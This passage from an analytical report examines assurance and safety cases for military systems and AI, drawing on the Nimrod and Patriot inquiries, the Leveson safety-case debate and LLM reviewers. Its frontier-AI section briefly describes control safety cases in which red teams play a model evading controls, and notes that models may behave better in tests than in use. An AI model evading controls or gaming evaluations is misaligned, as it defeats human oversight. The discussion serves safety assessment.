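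American programmes work mainly from a list of hazards. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E and last amended in September 2023, sets out the method. Engineers identify each hazard, rate the severity and probability of the accident it could cause, and look up the combination in a table that gives a high, serious, medium or low risk. They reduce the risk where they can, and an official accepts what remains. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. The executive who oversees several programmes must accept a serious risk, and the service's acquisition chief must accept a high one. Representatives of the users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

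An attack on a bus would be catastrophic, the worst of the four severity categories. The risk is serious if engineers rate the probability of an attack as remote, but medium if they rate it one step lower, as improbable, and the programme manager can accept a medium risk alone. For a learned system, there may be little evidence for choosing between the two ratings. Because software failures are hard to predict, the standard also requires more thorough analysis and testing the more control a program has.

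The American method gives each hazard a rating and each accepted risk a named owner. A long safety case can leave these unclear. But the method does not require an overall argument that the listed hazards are the ones that matter, or that the test range resembles the theatre where the system will be used. A programme can also build an assurance case, and the framework by Kapusta and colleagues was designed to reuse the method's hazard analyses.

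Newer American software policy also requires evidence more than argument. The US Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is mostly about developing and managing software, but a short passage covers every "AI-enabled capability". Developers or buyers of such a capability must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them in use. The instruction does not appear to require anyone to explain why a good score on those benchmarks would mean the system is acceptable for its mission.

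## What accident investigations show

An official can approve a system because its assurance case looks complete, and discover that the case was wrong only after an accident. Investigators then reconstruct what people knew, who checked it and which assumption failed. Two of the most detailed public accounts concern a British aircraft and an American air defence missile. Neither system used machine learning, but in both accidents people relied on a safeguard that was missing or broken.

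### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary.

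Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage, seeped into a bay and touched a very hot air duct. Some doubt remains because enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A coroner settled on a different source of fuel, which Haddon-Cave thought unrealistic. The manufacturers had introduced the design flaws when they fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

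The aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger, but Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

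The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares several of its claims with the real aircraft.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such system |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
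| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

A fleet of 30 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, would need about 67 years to reach a million hours, so the estimate for leaks should have looked odd to anyone who repaired leaks. The false claim about fire suppression may have done more harm than a blank entry because, as the authority points out, it could discourage a reviewer from thinking further about fire in that bay.

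Aircrew and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, could probably have corrected most of these errors. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few had known it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

### Why three organisations let the errors through

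BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and 30% "unclassified", without a risk rating. Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and the review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The project team could have found out by reading the reports carefully. But it had delegated the work to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, and it accepted what BAE Systems delivered. QinetiQ also signed off the work without having read any of the reports, and Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that it did so during a slide presentation. The project team later worked through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

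Three organisations were named on the Nimrod's safety case, but the second and third relied on the first. Their checks were therefore not independent, and the safety case received much less scrutiny than three separate checks would have given it.

All three also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. But the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old, the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. Most of the 30-year record was therefore weak evidence about the safety of an old Nimrod that refuelled often in the air. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The review concluded that this should have been a "wake up call".

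Haddon-Cave traced part of the failure to the ministry's leadership, which had pursued a 20% cut in support costs over five years while it reorganised. He rejected the coroner's charge of a "cavalier approach to safety" and blamed structure, culture and procedure instead. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

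### What the review changed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he later called "invaluable". He recommended a single, concise document for each type of aircraft, supported by one register of risks. He wanted the services and their regulator to write this document themselves instead of paying industry to do so, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also proposed renaming it a "risk case", so that its writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that the aircraft was safe.

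The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, a decision he welcomed in a statement that December (Haddon-Cave 2009, *Nimrod Review*). The accepted recommendations included an independent airworthiness authority, which became the Military Aviation Authority. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the authority's current manual still uses the old term. It defines a safety case as a "compelling" argument that a system is safe, almost the same definition that Haddon-Cave had wanted to replace.

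Some of the old habits also persisted. The authority reports that safety cases are "all too often" just stores of evidence, with nothing linking the evidence to the claim, and it found in audits that people understood safety cases poorly. Better rules and an independent regulator evidently did not solve the problem on their own.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American fighter, and killed three airmen. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the system's radar in response (Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*).

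The Patriot was deployed to stop ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success (2005). Batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the American fighter as a ballistic missile.

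The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports an RAF board of inquiry's findings on how a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world. When the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path met those criteria. The battery sent an identification signal and got no answer, and the battery crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them.

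The crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the object had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

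The crew also had little other information. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that every coalition aircraft used. The board believed that the missing equipment might have made those codes harder to obtain. The late shipment may therefore have weakened both the link to headquarters and the second identification check, two safeguards that had seemed independent.

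The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft whose equipment had failed, but the airmen could not follow it without knowing about the failure.

US Central Command's inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the battery had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's equipment. The RAF board, which shared information with the American investigators, listed that failure as a contributory factor alongside others, including the Patriot's criteria, firing doctrine and training.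 Both accounts can be true, but they imply different fixes. A new power supply would have saved this Tornado, but the next aircraft whose equipment failed would still have faced the same criteria and a crew with the same training.

### A failure already seen in exercises

The Defense Science Board task force found that the encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly" in Iraq. It had also done badly in many training exercises, so the failure was no surprise. The task force was puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Testing had already revealed the problem, and more of it would have added little unless someone had the money and authority to act on the results.

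The Patriot's operating protocol also suited a different war. It was largely automatic, as a defence against heavy missile attacks would need to be. In 30 days in Iraq, the system encountered nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If the software mistook only 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be shooting at a friendly aircraft almost a third of the time.

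The two shootdowns amount to about 1 in 20,000 sorties, and no affordable trial could have ruled out an error that rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was lower would take about 60,000 sorties without an error, more than were flown in the whole war. But testers could have looked for the mechanism directly by simulating a friendly aircraft that descended towards the radar with its identification equipment off, and watching what the software and the crew did.

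The task force recommended repairing the identification system, sharing information better between air defence systems, and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. Giving operators more control depends on the other two changes, because people tend to accept advice from a machine that is usually right, and a crew with one minute and no outside information has little basis for contradicting it. The full report is classified and may contain more about testing than the public summary does.

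### No published inquiry into a fielded AI system

No government appears to have published an investigation in 2025 or 2026 that establishes what part a fielded military AI system played in an accident. The incidents that AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 happened during tests.

The nearest case is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). As of late October, it had not published its findings, and the role of AI was unresolved.

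The public information about AI's role in this case comes from the press. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised that report, but its headline goes well beyond what Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His opinion is informed, but he was not reporting the inquiry's findings.

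Even if Bloomberg's account is entirely right, it does not establish what the AI did wrong. Maven may have repeated an old database entry that analysts would have trusted anyway, in which case the fault lay in the data. It may have failed to use newer evidence that it had. Or its speed may have led the staff to skip a check they used to make. Better records would address the first fault, software changes the second, and more time or more people the third. An inquiry could distinguish between these faults if the command kept logs of what Maven displayed, where the information came from and who looked at it.

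The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has already tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could help if the software has newer or different sources, but if it uses the same outdated records, it will confirm the same mistakes.

The absence of a published inquiry is only weak evidence that military AI is safe. If ten serious accidents had involved military AI, and each had a 10% chance of leading to a public report by now, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no report. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of seeing no report would be about 1 in 1,000. Nobody outside government knows the true chance of publication, and secrecy about targeting probably keeps it low.

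The British summary on the Tornado appeared 14 months after the shootdown, the Defense Science Board's took 22 months, and the Nimrod review came out three years after the crash. Nine months of silence therefore does not show that the Pentagon is hiding a finding about Maven.

### Which lessons apply to learned systems

The failures of review on the Nimrod had little to do with its technology. A project team could just as easily sign off a vehicle detector without reading the test report. A mismatch between the safety case and the system is an even greater danger with AI, because the Nimrod changed over decades, while a contractor can retrain a model every month and an agent's memory can change daily.

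The Patriot's broad criteria also have a close equivalent in a classifier trained on threats from all over the world. In a mostly friendly sky, most of its alarms could be false, as the vehicle detector's were in the desert. The remedy is also similar, which is to test with the mix of traffic the unit will meet and to train crews on false alarms.

Investigating a learned system would be harder. The RAF board could examine the Patriot's criteria, see that a descending Tornado met them and recommend tighter ones, but a neural network has no list of criteria to examine. Investigators could replay the recorded radar track with small changes to its speed or angle and see which changes altered the classification, but only if somebody had saved the track and the exact version of the model. A fix would also be less certain, because retraining the model on more Tornados could change how it classifies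 other aircraft.

### What case reports cannot measure

Unusually, the Patriot reports give both the number of accidents and the number of sorties. But two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 6,000. Many of those sorties may never have come within range of a Patriot, which would make the rate higher for the rest. For most accidents, investigators do not know how often people used the system without harm, so they cannot calculate a rate.

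Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. If a safety case lists 100 hazards and leaves 40 open, a reviewer before an accident sees 40 problems, while an investigator afterwards knows which one killed people. That does not excuse anyone who never read the list. The Nimrod review explains how a poor safety case allowed a fatal hazard to remain, but it cannot show how often poor safety cases lead to accidents, because nobody conducted a comparable inquiry into aircraft that did not crash, and some of their safety cases may have been just as bad.

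Safety cases that prevented an accident are even harder to find. Suppose that in 2004 a mechanic had read the entry for H73, pointed out that the bay had no fire suppression, and persuaded the RAF to stop using the duct in flight. XV230 would probably have landed safely, and the safety case would have saved 14 lives. But there would have been no inquiry to show this, and anyone who later looked for savings in the defence budget would have seen only £400,000 spent on documents for an aircraft that had never had that kind of fire.

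## Whether assurance cases are good evidence

An assurance case contains no new observations of a system, so it helps an official only if its argument is sound, or if somebody found and fixed a problem while writing or reviewing it. Engineers disagree about how often either happens, and neither side has much data.

### The case for an explicit argument

A conventional standard for critical software mostly lists the evidence that a developer must produce. Suppose a standard required every vehicle detector to find 80% of the vehicles in 2,000 test images. A developer could pass with images from its own test range without explaining why that range resembles the desert where a squadron will fly. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's technical archive, the main new feature of assurance cases is their explicit argument, which can help them adapt to new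 techniques faster than standards do.

Tracy White, who works in a regulated industry, said in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that people used to prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they carried out the required tasks, without explaining why those tasks are enough for their project. Another engineer in the discussion said that on a three-year project with 50 people, the safety case was a clean way to communicate with the rail authority and helped the team keep track of its safety work as people came and went.

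Britain turned to safety cases partly because its detailed safety rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. A government committee found this in the 1970s, and also found that the rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas. Military AI has a similar problem with rules, since programmes that use language models still have no settled test standard.

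Supporters of assurance cases want more effort spent on some systems than on others. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, describe the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb from an older British defence standard. The less familiar the problem and its solution, the more argument, evidence and independent review a system needs. A program that fills in supply forms would need little, while a targeting agent would need a great deal.

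### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic. She studied safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending them for American offshore drilling, and published her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In the 2014 discussion, Leveson put confirmation bias first. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and so do reviewers of their argument. She added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

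Supporters accept much of this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo those of the Nimrod review. The usual answer is to have someone else challenge the argument. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that the British and Australian offshore regimes rely on rigorous challenge by a regulator for this reason. He knows those regimes well but is not neutral, since he worked on the British regime and was the main architect of the Australian regulator.

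Leveson also argued that a required procedure avoids the bias, because the developer does not choose what to tell the regulator. The rail engineer thought the bias affects every kind of regulation. Both have a point. If a standard requires 300 images taken at dusk, the developer of a vehicle detector cannot leave them out. But an engineer who follows a required hazard analysis still decides which hazards to list and estimates how likely each one is, and can be too optimistic about both.

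The developer's commercial interest makes the bias worse. Leveson reported that some of the American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape strict procedural standards and save money on hazard analysis. Wilkinson answered that in Britain safety cases came out of a respected public inquiry, and that companies found them neither cheap nor easy. Both accounts can be true, because how strict the regulator is can determine how much a safety case costs and how freely the company can write it.

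### Recorded doubts

Safety engineers have also tried to include reasons to doubt an argument, which they call defeaters, in the assurance case itself. If a case cites a test as evidence that a detector finds 80% of vehicles in the desert, a rebutting defeater would be another trial in which it found only 60%. An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the developer had seen the test images. The detector might still find 80% of vehicles, but the test would no longer be a good reason to believe it. An extension of Goal Structuring Notation has symbols for both kinds.

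In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a team lists the ways a claim could be false, its evidence could be wrong, or the claim could fail to follow even from good evidence. The team becomes more confident in the claim as it rules out these doubts. If it has ruled out eight of ten, it reports eight out of ten and names the other two.

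That fraction is not a probability, because one of the two remaining doubts may be serious enough to invalidate the whole case. A team could raise the score from 8 out of 10 to 18 out of 20 by adding ten trivial doubts and ruling them all out. The list is most useful to a reviewer who ignores the score and reads the remaining doubts.

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed a more demanding approach called Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, aim for "indefeasible confidence", which roughly means that nobody can think of a further credible doubt that would change the decision. They assess a case in four ways, which a reviewer could apply to the vehicle detector as follows:

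- Logical soundness: if every subclaim were true, would the top claim have to be true? It would not if analysts never opened the images without alarms.
- Probability: how strongly does each piece of evidence support its claim?
- Dialectical examination: can people who want to defeat the argument do so?
- Residual risks: which doubts remain, and are they small enough to accept?

The Pentagon has paid for some of this work through ARCOS, a research programme to speed up the certification of military software. NCC Group (2024), which owns Adelard, presented methods and software for Assurance 2.0 from an ARCOS project.

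Assurance 2.0 answers Leveson's objection better than a conventional case, because the team must include doubts in what it delivers. But a developer can still list only the doubts that are easy to answer, and an enemy may think of one that nobody listed. Someone outside the project should therefore add doubts too, and the team should not be able to delete them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether recorded doubts help reviewers find fatal flaws. One participant in the 2014 discussion, however, listed the worry that an explicit safety argument may increase confirmation bias and make good review harder.

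### Long documents and scarce reviewers

Challenging an assurance case well requires someone who understands the system. Leveson doubted that governments could hire enough such people, since reviewers must be able to judge any kind of argument a developer may use. She described a European regulator who relied on probability calculations because the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand. He could not tell her, when she asked, how he knew whether the calculations were reasonable.

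Leveson's figures from offshore drilling show how much regulators' resources differ. Norway had about 100 people doing compliance and audit work for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or roughly 58 installations each. Wilkinson agreed that a safety case regime needs a strong regulator, but he thought that Leveson had paid too little attention to the regulator's role, and that British and Australian regulators had better status and pay than American ones, at least in the past. Both therefore think a case is worth little without a capable reviewer, and they differ mainly over whether governments will pay for one.

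Assurance cases are also long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. At three minutes a page, a reviewer would need more than 25 hours to read the case without the supporting documents. Reviewers sometimes have to dig the argument out of such a file, which specialists call "industrial archaeology". If this takes too long, they may comment on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

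Supporters reply that a clear diagram and a short summary reduce the searching readers have to do. Researchers have also proposed modular cases, in which a team can revise the part about the camera without changing the part about training. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that it is still unclear whether modular cases will be more widely adopted.

Writing an assurance case also takes time away from engineering. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. A simple safeguard would be to record which design changes result from the case. If a team works on a case for a year without changing the design, either the design was unusually good or the team didn't look hard enough for flaws.

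### Prescribed rules as an alternative

Leveson pointed out that some of the safest industries, such as civil aviation, rely on prescriptive regulation instead of safety cases. So does SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record. Wilkinson thought submarines a poor comparison, since one organisation runs submarines of a few similar designs, while many companies run offshore installations that are often unique. He also found no support for Leveson's claim that accident rates in offshore oil were much higher under safety cases. These comparisons don't settle whether safety cases make an industry safer, because industries differ in too many other ways.

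Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University (2010) raised a related objection in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*. They agreed that software fails in its own ways, but asked whether this justified regulating it differently from bridges and other classical engineering. They wanted certifiers to examine the product and thought the developer's process should be irrelevant. Habli and colleagues cite the group's *Software Certification* for the view that effort would be better spent on strict standards for each field.

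A standard depends on an argument too, since someone has to decide that its tests are sufficient. But a committee of experts with no product to sell can make that argument once, instead of leaving each contractor to make its own. This would work well for vehicle detectors, because many programmes buy them and testers know how to evaluate them. It would not yet work for agents with long memories, because no committee knows which tests would be sufficient.

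Leveson and Thomas (2023) take the criticism further in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, arguing that engineers have to design safety into a complex system from the start and that assurance after the fact is no longer practical. In many software accidents, the software did exactly what its requirements called for, but the requirements were wrong. York's researchers also want teams to build the assurance case during design, and Habli and colleagues reject the assumption that developers only write a case at the end. Whether teams under deadline follow that advice remains in dispute.

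*Software Certification* (Kelly, 2014) seems to offer the best compromise. Kelly helped to develop Goal Structuring Notation, but criticised both people who write an assurance case and ignore the experience contained in standards, and people who think complying with standards is enough. A programme could use standard tests where they exist and write an argument only for what they do not cover, such as whether the test range resembles the theatre of operations.

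### What practitioners report

NASA sponsored the most direct attempt to find out whether assurance cases work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. They identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, including that cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility and organise information better, and offer an efficient route to certification. An earlier report by Rinehart and colleagues described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields.

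Habli and colleagues call this work valuable, but point out that it is based entirely on published literature, little of it systematic, and on what interviewees said about their own work. It can show why people value assurance cases and how they think the benefits arise, but not that a project with a case had fewer accidents than it would have had without one.

Other studies have the same limit. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) drew on in-depth interviews with nine practitioners. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits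 justified the cost.

Such testimony deserves some weight. An engineer who found a missing fire alarm while writing a safety case can reliably report the discovery, but can't tell whether a good checklist would have found it for a tenth of the money. Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing safety cases, conclude that the evidence for the value of these cases is weak.

### Attempts to measure confidence

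There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether a formula can turn an assurance case into a reliable confidence figure. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce the techniques' published examples, then changed the examples slightly and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible answers for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

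In one test, Graydon and Holloway used a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence for every hazard was good, the technique gave a sufficiency score of 0.80 to the claim that all 21 were under control. They then made the evidence for one hazard very bad, which cut that hazard's score from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. But the claim that all 21 hazards are under control cannot be more believable than the weakest of the 21 claims about individual hazards.

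Merging 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one lowered the overall score to 0.08, which made the system unacceptable, even though neither the system nor the evidence had changed. A contractor could therefore have passed by splitting its hazards into smaller ones.

With another technique, when confidence that engineers had found all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

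These counterexamples prove that the techniques can mislead, but not how often. A technique might still be accurate in ordinary cases, but showing this would take experiments that its inventors had not done. Adding up the doubts, as in the detector's assurance case, avoids the error with the 21 hazards because a single large doubt makes the total large, but this method still relies on percentages that nobody can check.

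Graydon and Holloway also describe one of the few experiments on how people judge such arguments. Researchers gave 31 master's students short argument steps and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how strongly the premises supported the conclusion. When the same student rated the same step again, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. The researchers' formula differed from the students' ratings by about as much, which is encouraging for the formula, though the researchers had used the same ratings to tune it. The students judged only isolated steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an experienced reviewer would find a fatal flaw in a 500-page file.

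In a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about another technique, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral. The published papers mention no precautions against respondents giving the answers the researchers hoped for.

### AI models as reviewers

If good reviewers are scarce, AI models might do some of the reviewing. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most did fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. But the models also invented problems and made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

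All four models are now well behind the best available, so the study probably underestimates what current models can do. Repeating it with newer models would not fix its scoring, which rated reviews on how coherent, useful and informative they were. A review could do well on all three and still miss a flawed claim that could get someone killed. To measure how well models catch such flaws, researchers would have to plant known ones and count how many each model finds.

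A model may already be useful for suggesting doubts, because it isn't subject to the fatigue or social pressure that can stop people from raising them. But people have to sort through its output. If it lists 200 doubts and an engineer needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them takes about 33 hours, and perhaps three will matter. That could be well worth the time for a targeting agent but not for a supply form.

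An AI model should not review an assurance case that it helped to write. A contractor could keep revising the text until the model approved it, without improving the system. As with AI judges of agents, a test team would need to check the model's reviews against those of its own experts.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Armed forces increasingly build on commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for these models, for use in both company self-regulation and government regulation. Each case would be an argument that a model is safe enough "in a given operational context".

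The UK AI Security Institute has helped develop templates for assurance cases. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the developer claims that a model cannot do serious harm even if someone misuses it. For cyber attacks, testers would list the ways a model could help an attacker, design tasks that stand in for the hard steps, and try their best to get the model to complete them. If the model fails them all, it probably cannot help with a real attack.

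That argument stops working once models become capable enough. Frontier models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, so a developer can hardly claim that its best model is unable to hack. It has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model, or that monitoring would catch it in time. The institute has also helped sketch a case of this kind, in which red teams act as a model trying to evade the controls. The conclusion depends on the red team being at least as resourceful as the model, which is harder to judge than whether a model failed a task.

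OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and then to release. This could help the company notice a missing test before a model is in use. Leveson's objection about bias applies to a safety case offered as assurance to outsiders if the same company writes the case, reviews it and earns money from the release.

Frontier models also have problems that an oil platform does not. A model may behave better in a test than in use. Developers release new models every few months, so a reviewer may still be reading one case when the next model arrives. There is also no long accident record to show which arguments tend to fail. These are good reasons to distrust a confident top claim, but writing the case can still be useful, because a developer that has to explain why its tests cover sabotage may discover that they don't.

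### Using a vendor's case for a military purpose

Suppose an army wants to run a commercial language model on a classified network, as part of an agent that prepares targets. The vendor has a good safety case for the public version. Some of the safety case's claims could still be useful to the army, but others depend on conditions that no longer hold.

| Vendor's claim | When the army can reuse it | What the army still has to show |
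|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon | It uses the same version without further training | Its own tools and data do not add the missing knowledge |
| Filters block dangerous requests | The same filters run on the classified network | The filters do not block legitimate military work |
| The vendor's staff detect misuse | They can see the army's traffic, which is unlikely | Its own staff can detect misuse |
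| The model answers factual questions accurately | The army's questions resemble the vendor's tests | The model is accurate on intercepted messages and old maps |

Even if the army could reuse all four claims, they would not show that the agent proposes lawful and useful targets. The vendor was concerned with harm to the public and probably never considered the risk that the agent would miss a rocket launcher. A refusal that protects the public might also be dangerous in a headquarters that depends on an answer.

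The top claim in the framework by Kapusta and colleagues has the same restriction, as it applies only while a system is "operating within its defined scope". If the army changes the scope, it needs a new argument, although it may keep some of the old evidence. The army could sensibly use the vendor's case as one module of its own. The vendor would list the conditions on which its claims depend, such as the version, the filters and the permitted tools. The army would then have to show that each condition holds on its network and write the rest of the case itself.

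An assurance case is good evidence only if the army can inspect the evidence behind it. Leveson noted that design details are often proprietary, which prevents independent review of a safety case. A vendor might offer a ten-page summary and keep the test results secret. The army could use the summary to decide what to test, but should not count it as proof that the system has passed a test.

### Studies that would test the dispute

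Officials would most like to know whether assurance cases prevent accidents, but that is very hard to measure. Suppose 1 programme in 100 has a serious accident each year and assurance cases halve the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 4,700 programme-years with cases and as many without. With 100 programmes in each group, the study would take 47 years. Researchers therefore have to test the steps by which a case is supposed to prevent accidents.

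Supporters expect an explicit argument to help reviewers find flaws, while Leveson expects it to persuade them that the system is safe. In the 2014 discussion, Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, suggested experiments on this, including on whether reviewers do worse when led to expect a safe system. Researchers could plant serious flaws in realistic files and divide reviewers into three groups, giving one only the evidence, another the evidence and the argument, and the third both of these and a list of doubts. If the argument raised the share of flaws found from 40% to 60%, about 100 independent reviews in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Some files should have no planted flaws, so that researchers can tell whether a group is finding more real problems or just reporting more.

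The sides also disagree about whether assurance cases are better than prescribed procedures. Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare teams using a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would observe how well each team came to understand its software's hazards, then track safety incidents for five years. A clearer argument might make little difference for a familiar wheel-braking system but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis itself. If safety cases made no difference for either, critics would have a strong argument for spending the money elsewhere. Habli and colleagues admit that the study would be expensive, and consider close observation of real projects more practical.

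A ministry could more easily test whether independent challenge can overcome a developer's interest. It could have each contractor list its own doubts, then pay an outside team for every serious one the contractor left out. If outsiders rarely found any, self-written cases would deserve more trust than Leveson gives them. If they often did, the ministry would know it has to keep paying for outside review.

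Graydon and Holloway propose testing techniques that produce confidence figures by checking whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results, and whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system also give similar results. The hardest check is whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents and incidents. Researchers have rarely been able to do this because safety cases are usually confidential. Defence ministries already hold many of these cases, and if Congress adopts the proposed incident reporting programme, the Pentagon would also have incident records to compare with them.

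## Staff, money and test facilities

If analysts check 50 of a vehicle detector's alarms and 50 unflagged image tiles every day, at a minute each, monitoring it takes about 600 hours a year, or a third of a full-time job. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, and its officials thought the true number was higher. Monitoring all 378 at the same rate would take nearly 130 people. The checking needed varies by use, from less than this for an assistant that drafts travel paperwork to far more for a targeting agent.

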